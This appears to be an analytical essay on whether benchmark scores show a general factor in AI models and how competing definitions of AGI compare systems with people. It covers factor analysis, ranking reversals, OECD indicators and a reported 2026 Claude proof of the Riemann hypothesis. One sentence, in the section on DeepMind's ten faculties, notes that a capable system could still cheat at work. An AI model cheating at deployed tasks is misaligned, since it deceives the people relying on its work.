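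Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider mix of benchmarks, and the first component explained only about half the variance. All of these results contradict the assumption that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive and attributes to many leaderboards.

Part of the difference from human results comes from the length of the tests. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median of 300 questions, many more than a person could answer without tiring. Random error weakens correlations, and longer tests have less of it. The researchers doubt that test length explains the whole difference.

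A stricter test of the factor is to predict scores left out of its calculation. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the rest, concentrating on four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks. A plain average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance in these four, compared with 46% for release date and model size alone. Using three factors instead of one average predicted 81%, so a single average loses a little information. The average for each benchmark included the other three of its kind, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for an entirely new sort of work.

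### How often rankings reverse

A strong general factor still leaves room for reversals. If scores follow a bell-shaped pattern and two tests have a correlation of r, then for two systems picked at random

probability that they swap places = arccos(r) / π.

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which corresponds to two models swapping places between benchmarks about 23% of the time. In the study of 241 mice, the first factor explained 38% of the variance across five tests. That implies an average correlation of only about 0.2, so two mice would swap places between tests about 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The middle reading therefore matters for mice even though they have a g.

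The 23% figure probably understates the problem for most buyers of AI models, because it includes pairs of very unequal models, such as one from 2023 and one from 2026, which almost any benchmark will rank correctly. A buyer usually chooses between leading models released within a few months of each other, and their ranking changes more often from one benchmark to another.

### Age, size, data and similar tests

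Benchmark scores can rise together without any shared ability if the models differ mainly in age. Suppose developers work separately on law and chemistry and improve their models at both every year. Old models will score badly on both and new ones well, so the correlation will be high, even if the two scores are uncorrelated among models released in the same month.

Krakauer tested this by removing the upward trend from each benchmark. The first component fell from 90% of the variance to 77%, which suggests that age explains part of the factor but not most of it. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%, though with only 96 rows, the true fall could have been anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Both analyses still found one dominant factor after the correction.

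Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since models began to reason step by step. It explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, and 64% after September 2024. But the second figure comes from only four models, which would give about 60% by chance even if the four tests were unrelated, so we cannot infer from it whether the factor weakened. Krakauer acknowledges that there were too few models to be sure. Zhu's larger sample, from July 2026, still has a single dominant factor.

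Model size is another possible cause of the correlation between tasks, since larger models tend to do better at everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 19 reasoning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and rose with the number of parameters. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remains unexplained by size.

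Kearns also proposes a new statistical model that includes the AI models' size and allows for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%. It replaced the dominant factor with two of similar importance, at 41% and 36%. Kearns presents the dominant factor as a stand-in for size that the new model removes. However, the same split appeared when the statistical model allowed for the flattening but left size out, so including size did not cause it. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment made the first factor stronger. The number of factors researchers find therefore depends on their methods as well as on the AI models they study.

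Even if size explained the whole factor, the factor could still reflect a real general ability. Among primates, G rises with brain size, and few people conclude from this that G is an illusion. Whether the factor reflects a general ability depends on why size helps. A larger network might reason better, or it might just have room for more separate skills. In Huang and colleagues' simplified network, extra size only made room for a rare task alongside a common one. A collection of such networks could have a general factor without any ability that both tasks share.

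Some models may also score higher across tasks because their developers can afford more and better data in every field at once. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, in which every ability needs separate work and customers want all of them, as opposed to a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability would improve performance everywhere. Shared training data is often suggested as a cause too, because most language models learn from much the same internet text, but data that all models have in common cannot explain why some score higher than others.

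Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component. Claude models of the time scored high on it because they were good at acting as agents and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's known priorities. Training otherwise identical models on different amounts of mathematics and law would be a direct test. If extra mathematics also improved legal reasoning, that would favour the deep world. If each kind of data helped only its own subject, the factor among commercial models would mostly reflect their developers' budgets.

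Finally, the benchmarks may agree because they resemble one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Similar subject matter does not seem to be the main reason. In Epoch AI's comparison, benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. But nearly all benchmarks consist of well-defined problems that can be given to a system on a computer, so their agreement is little evidence about work that does not take that form.

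The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of tests. All these studies compared language models, which their developers designed to do many things. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Adding a few hundred such specialists to the table would weaken the factor or eliminate it.

### Correlation without a common cause

A general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument against Spearman in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. With five such tests, the first component explains about 60% of the variance, which is close to the largest estimates for people.

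Abilities could also start out independent and then help one another to develop, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore separates the statistical g from a psychological g that would cause the scores. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the same objection to Burkart and colleagues, arguing that a statistical abstraction cannot explain how an animal's mind works or evolved. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* appropriately treats the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

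After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But removing the general factor is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are better evidence for specialisation. One was between competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and the other was between school arithmetic and writing code.

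One test score can predict another without a common cause. In Thomson's example, a score on one test predicts a quarter of the variance in another because the tests share skills. The cause matters when someone changes the system. If a developer trains a model on one benchmark, a general ability would raise its other scores too, whereas separate skills would improve only the tests that use them. The developer cannot tell which will happen from an old correlation between benchmarks. The working-memory experiment with mice is therefore stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than any of the tables of AI scores, even though the factor in mice is much weaker.

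### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

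Nobody had a proof beforehand, so Claude could not have memorised one, although it could still have practised on related mathematics. People often doubt high benchmark scores because the answers may have been in the training data, and that doubt does not apply here. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so the proof was not an isolated success.

A defender of niche-relativity can reply that mathematics is an unusually favourable niche. When a computer can check a proof exactly, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that pass, and developers can reward correct answers in training without an expert judging each one. Few other jobs offer feedback that is so reliable and easy to get. A manager who chooses the wrong strategy may not find out for years, and may never know what the alternative would have achieved.

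Results outside mathematics support part of this reply. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in the same month as the proof, failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, succeeding on 41.3%. A client's opinion of an animation is much harder to turn into a training signal than a proof that a computer can check.

But exact checking can only reject a bad proof. The system still has to find a good one, and there are far too many possible proofs to search blindly. Finding a proof for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years took a great deal of ability, whatever made that ability possible to train. Mathematics is also a much broader niche than a chess program's, and the model family that produced the proof also writes software and completes freelance projects.

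The proof is therefore good evidence against a strong reading that treats models as bundles of narrow, practised skills. It is little evidence against the middle reading, which allows for a system that leads in one niche and trails in another. It is also a single result, and a mathematician guided the approach for much of the way, so we cannot infer from it how abilities vary together. To study that, researchers could follow a series of models and compare their progress on problems that can be checked exactly with their progress on work that only people can judge. If gains in proof-writing regularly came with similar gains in human-judged work, without separate training for that work, the case for a general ability would be much stronger.

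### Assessing generality instead of intelligence

Some researchers think that evaluators should stop asking about intelligence and measure breadth directly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, stability that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and realism that a hidden property called intelligence produces the good performance. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

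generality = average performance on tasks drawn from a chosen distribution.

In one thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot in all three sports, which makes it versatile. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

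The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden property. It does not refute realism, because Dhar and colleagues allow the hidden property to be a list of several numbers. A list with one number for each sport would satisfy their definition, no matter how incompatible the sports were. That form of realism is too weak to be worth denying. The more interesting claim is that one or two numbers are enough to describe ability across many tasks, and studies of general factors suggest that this is roughly true of language models.

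Dhar and colleagues also point out that models which do well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to measure intelligence, are not always the ones people prefer to use. This is a fair criticism of relying on ARC-AGI, but a few disagreements between selected benchmarks are weaker evidence about general ability than a median correlation of 0.73 across many benchmarks.

One problem with their proposal is that they use "generality" to mean both average performance and the 2021 measure of how far a system's successes spread across levels of difficulty. A system with a poor average can have a perfect score on the 2021 measure, so evaluators would have to report both numbers or say which one they mean.

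The statistical part of their argument is more useful. They show that averaging over n independent tasks divides an estimate's error by about √n, so 16 tasks would give about a quarter of the error of one. This applies when the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. Adding questions to a single task is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because a model's score on even a thousand questions about contracts is weak evidence of how it will do at chemistry.

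Someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, so generality in this sense is as relative to a niche as Goertzel's measure. Dhar and colleagues could accept that, since they want evaluation to follow how people use models. They are also right that a buyer can predict a model's performance from its other scores without deciding whether intelligence is real. That question matters more to a developer who wants to know whether training a model in mathematics will improve its medical advice, since that depends on whether both use the same underlying ability.

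## What current claims of artificial general intelligence measure against

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia head Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced Astra's most striking score, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

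OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The environment is the economy, and success means doing work that people pay for. The charter does not say whether physical work counts, or whether a system has to beat average workers or the best ones. Suppose desk jobs accounted for 45% of the value of all work. A system that beat people at every desk job but could do nothing physical would qualify only if physical work were excluded.

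### A well-educated adult as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The list has ten components, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI.

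| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

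To do well at storing memories, a system must, for example, remember the gist of a story or keep following a user's preferences over time. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, but nobody could tell that from its total score of 57%. A person who could form no new memories would need constant help, however good they were at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only two models, so the figures are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

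Because AGI requires full marks, the weights affect how close a system seems to be but not whether it qualifies. Memory takes up three of the ten components. If those three were merged into one and all eight counted equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65% without any change in its answers. A score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, since the remaining abilities may be much harder to build than the others.

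The tests leave out movement and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than its limbs and sensors. But the tests do include musical rhythm, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, and the writing tests cover English spelling and punctuation. These choices are reasonable for comparing a system with an educated English speaker but would be odd in a universal test.

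Factor analysis works from differences between people, so a theory built on it could miss something that every healthy adult does equally well and a machine can't do at all. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by including many tasks that most people find easy.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but doesn't add up their scores. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

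They propose three steps:

1. Test the system on private tasks for each faculty, with an independent organisation checking the tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

Nobody has yet produced a full profile this way. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build more tests.

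Whether a system scores above the human median depends on which people are sampled. If the median score on a reasoning test is 65 among people who finished secondary school and 75 among graduates, a system that scores 70 is above the median for the first group and below it for the second.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 is above the median on everything. Most people would therefore fail this standard, and a system could fail it while being as capable as most people. A fairer test of whether a system resembles a typical person would be to count how many people have a profile at least as uneven as the system's.

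Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get and outsiders often can't separate its parts. They admit this causes problems. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

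Burnell and colleagues separate the ten faculties from a system's speed, which depends partly on hardware, and from its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. A system with an excellent profile could therefore still cheat at work, and they say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years developing nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. The scales cover language, problem solving, social interaction, creativity, metacognition, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, the lowest covering problems that AI solved long ago and the highest covering every aspect of the human ability. A system reaches a level if it consistently and reliably shows most of what that level describes.

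Experts assign the levels using benchmarks and examples. Their ratings from November 2024 put the best language models at about level 3 for language. In problem solving, the models could handle questions in everyday wording, which belongs to level 3, but the kinds of problem they solved reliably were closer to level 1. The OECD's own *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that the ratings needed updating even for the systems of 2025.

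Having a body counts towards a system's level on the social scale. GPT-4o was at level 2 because it had a good social memory but no body and little ability to read social cues. Sony's robot AIBO, also at level 2, had a body but was worse at solving social problems. Their shared level would therefore be of little use to someone choosing a companion for a patient or a system to answer letters.

The top levels also require more than any person can do. Level 5 for language includes learning any language on the fly from a little data, and level 5 for social interaction includes unlimited social memory and fitting into any social environment. A system could equal people in every respect and still be at level 4. Rating a sample of people on the same scales would show where human performance falls.

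### The argument in *Nature* and the replies

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that leading language models already have general intelligence, which they define as breadth across many fields together with real strength in each. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they first remove requirements that people don't meet either. They don't require an AI system to be perfect or able to do everything, because no person is. Nor do they require it to think the way people do or to surpass them.

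They then considered three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects; and revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They held that models had reached the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much less evidence. Claude's proof, nine months later, is a strong candidate for the third.

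The argument assumes that people have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the article by several philosophers, includes a passage in which Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it. Their argument therefore can't refute the strong reading of niche-relativity, and they don't claim that it does.

One of those philosophers, Daniel Story, noticed that the standard shifts. Chen and colleagues start by describing AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics say that some of these tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for one biased towards humans. They cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is good evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but he grew up with a body that moved, so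 he isn't evidence that intelligence can develop without one. Story's objection is right, and Chen and colleagues could meet it by limiting their claim to tasks that people can do through text.

Language models have been compared to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Which view is right depends on the job, since a system that waits for questions could be an excellent adviser but would be a poor manager.

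In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of one of the replies *Nature* published, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that high benchmark scores are not evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar environments. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement while the models stayed confident. Comparing only the ratings would miss this difference, which matters a great deal in medicine or law.

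Their treatment of mathematics has aged badly. They dismissed solutions to open problems as mostly a rapid search through existing techniques, and said some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. That explanation doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have worked on. Their doubts about ordinary work have held up better, since none of the models Hong tried on Epoch AI's tasks in late 2026 met the standard for an employee.

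They also say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, and that later economic definitions weakened it. But Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, so replacing people at work was part of the idea from the start.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models alike. He argues that we don't know how the human mind produces its behaviour, but we do know that a language model works by statistical prediction, and that this explains what it does without any need for intelligence. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No machine could pass that test, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. We would not conclude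 that people had never been intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher in the *Daily Nous* discussion, points out that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a conversation without being intelligent. So behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the system, as the case of Clever Hans also shows. But no real table could list the answers to problems that nobody has solved, so new results in mathematics are much stronger evidence than conversation.

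*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question of whether a system has human-level intelligence. Such intelligence is a bundle of related abilities, and a system can have many of them and lack others, so answering either "yes" or "no" is misleading.

### From human limits to specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues reject nearly every definition of AGI on one of three grounds. Some definitions set an impossible standard, such as doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Others are inconsistent because they call human abilities general when people are specialised. OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of such work keeps growing.

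The first complaint is unfair to Legg and Hutter, whose formula is a scale and can rank systems even if none of them can reach the top. The second complaint is largely about terminology, since someone who wants AI that can do what an educated adult can do may not care whether "general" is the right word for it.

Another proposed goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with it could learn to do better than people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. The proposed measure is how fast the system learns. The proposal acknowledges that this resembles Chollet's measure, but it avoids using people as the benchmark.

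The case for giving up generality starts from the fact that people are specialised and still very useful. AI doesn't have to be general to be useful either, but that doesn't mean breadth isn't worth having. A hospital might get a lot of use from a system that only reads X-rays and still prefer one that could also answer patients' questions.

They then argue for specialisation on the grounds that resources are limited. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, so a specialist will beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others. Suppose two tasks each take 10 units of training, but 6 of those units teach skills that both tasks need. Training two specialists takes 20 units, while training one system for both takes 14. With a budget of 14, the single system can learn both tasks, whereas two specialists with 7 units each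 would learn neither. If the tasks share nothing, or learning one interferes with the other, the single system loses this advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their conclusion relies on the second.

The best example in the case for specialised systems is AlphaFold, which was designed to predict the shapes of proteins and was far more accurate than earlier methods. But Claude is a much broader system, and it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That isn't a controlled comparison, since nobody gave a specialised system the same resources, but it does mean that breadth hasn't kept a system from reaching the top of a very demanding field.

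The proposed goal also reintroduces generality, because a system that could learn anything people can do would need to be a very general learner, even if each copy then specialised. The goal is no easier to assess than OpenAI's definition, because someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure learning speed. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside human ability to those with "utility", which they leave undefined. Their argument is a good reason to buy a specialist system for a narrow, valuable job, but not for developers to stop aiming at breadth when they don't know what their users will need.

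### Realists and pluralists

Some of these disputes stem from different ideas of what intelligence is. Oldenburg and colleagues call people realists if they think intelligence is one universal process that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are several processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in its own setting. A thoroughgoing pluralist considers it a mistake to compare the intelligence of different systems at all, while the middle reading allows comparison within a niche.

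Realists and pluralists can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When GPT-4 did well in many fields, a group led by Sébastien Bubeck saw the model as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Mitchell had already warned against this kind of inference, quoting a remark that compared it to treating the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards the moon. A realist might see GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories as a missing part that engineers can add, while a pluralist might see it as a sign that the model is a different kind of thing from a person.

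More evidence could settle part of this disagreement. The realist's explanation would look more plausible if giving models a lasting memory also reduced their other weaknesses, and the pluralist's would if each weakness needed its own fix.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out a serious problem with pluralism. If any strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist could talk about other properties instead, such as efficiency or danger to others. Another option is to pick one niche, define success there, and accept that some systems will fail.

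### Why use a human standard?

For many decisions, the human niche is the obvious one to measure against. People designed offices, software, schools and laws around what people can do. An AI system that takes over someone's job has to deal with the same documents, customers and deadlines, so an employer choosing between the system and a person needs to know how they compare at that work. Abilities the job doesn't require, such as echolocation, don't matter to the employer.

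The OECD has built on this idea by matching its indicators to occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes an index of the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means the occupation is more exposed to current AI. The index is more useful to someone planning a training programme than a judgement on whether AGI has arrived, but it will mislead them if the ratings are two years old.

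Human results also make scores easier to interpret. A score of 70% could be excellent or terrible, but a hospital can make sense of a result that beats 60% of qualified nurses. The weak reading is consistent with all of this and requires only that whoever reports the comparison says which people took part and under what conditions. Current definitions differ considerably on these points, as the table shows.

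| Definition or claim | Environment | What counts as success | Body | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Doing better than people | Not stated | "Humans" |
| Well-educated adult | Psychological tests | Correct and, for some tasks, fast answers | Sight and hearing, but no touch or physical movement | A well-educated adult |
| Ten faculties | Private tests of each faculty | Beating a high percentage of people | Can include movement | Representative adults who finished secondary school |
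| Capability indicators | Abilities used in life and work | Reliable performance, as judged by experts | Needed on several scales | Full human ability |
| Argument in *Nature* | Mostly written questions and problems | Strong performance in many fields | Not needed | Individual people, including experts |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Human tasks and other useful ones | Learning quickly | Depends on the task | People, as a level to exceed |

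A human standard is a poor choice when the decision doesn't depend on how people perform. A bank that wants to know whether its encryption is safe has to find out whether an AI system can break it, and a chemist who needs the shape of a protein has to find out whether the system can predict it. Comparing the system with a well-educated adult helps neither of them. A human standard also does harm when people take "below human level" to mean "not very capable".

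### Rewriting a broad claim

The claim that AI already has human-level general intelligence can be rewritten to name its niche:

*When someone gives them a written problem, the leading language models of early 2026 perform as well as trained experts on olympiad mathematics and on PhD-level questions in several subjects. They can also hold a text conversation as well as an ordinary adult. They do this without a body, and only when asked.*

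This version of the claim is much easier to check, though a tester would still have to specify the subjects, time limit, tools and harness. Researchers could give new problems to models and experts under the same conditions, and the claim would be wrong if the experts did clearly better. Story's objection no longer applies because the claim doesn't cover tasks that need a body. Chen and colleagues could accept both this claim and Marcus's evidence about ordinary jobs, since the two concern different kinds of work.

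Replacing "general" with a list of past successes mainly loses what the word implied about tasks nobody has tested. Someone who believes the broader claim can recover some of this by making a prediction, for example that a model will beat the median adult on at least nine out of ten new kinds of written task, chosen by people who have never seen the model work. This would be riskier to claim than the list, but more interesting if true.

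The rewritten claim is also too long for a headline, and people sometimes want a single word to settle a practical question. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use "AGI" this way. Under the agreement they updated in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI announced AGI and a panel of experts confirmed it, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that the companies have since replaced that condition with fixed dates.
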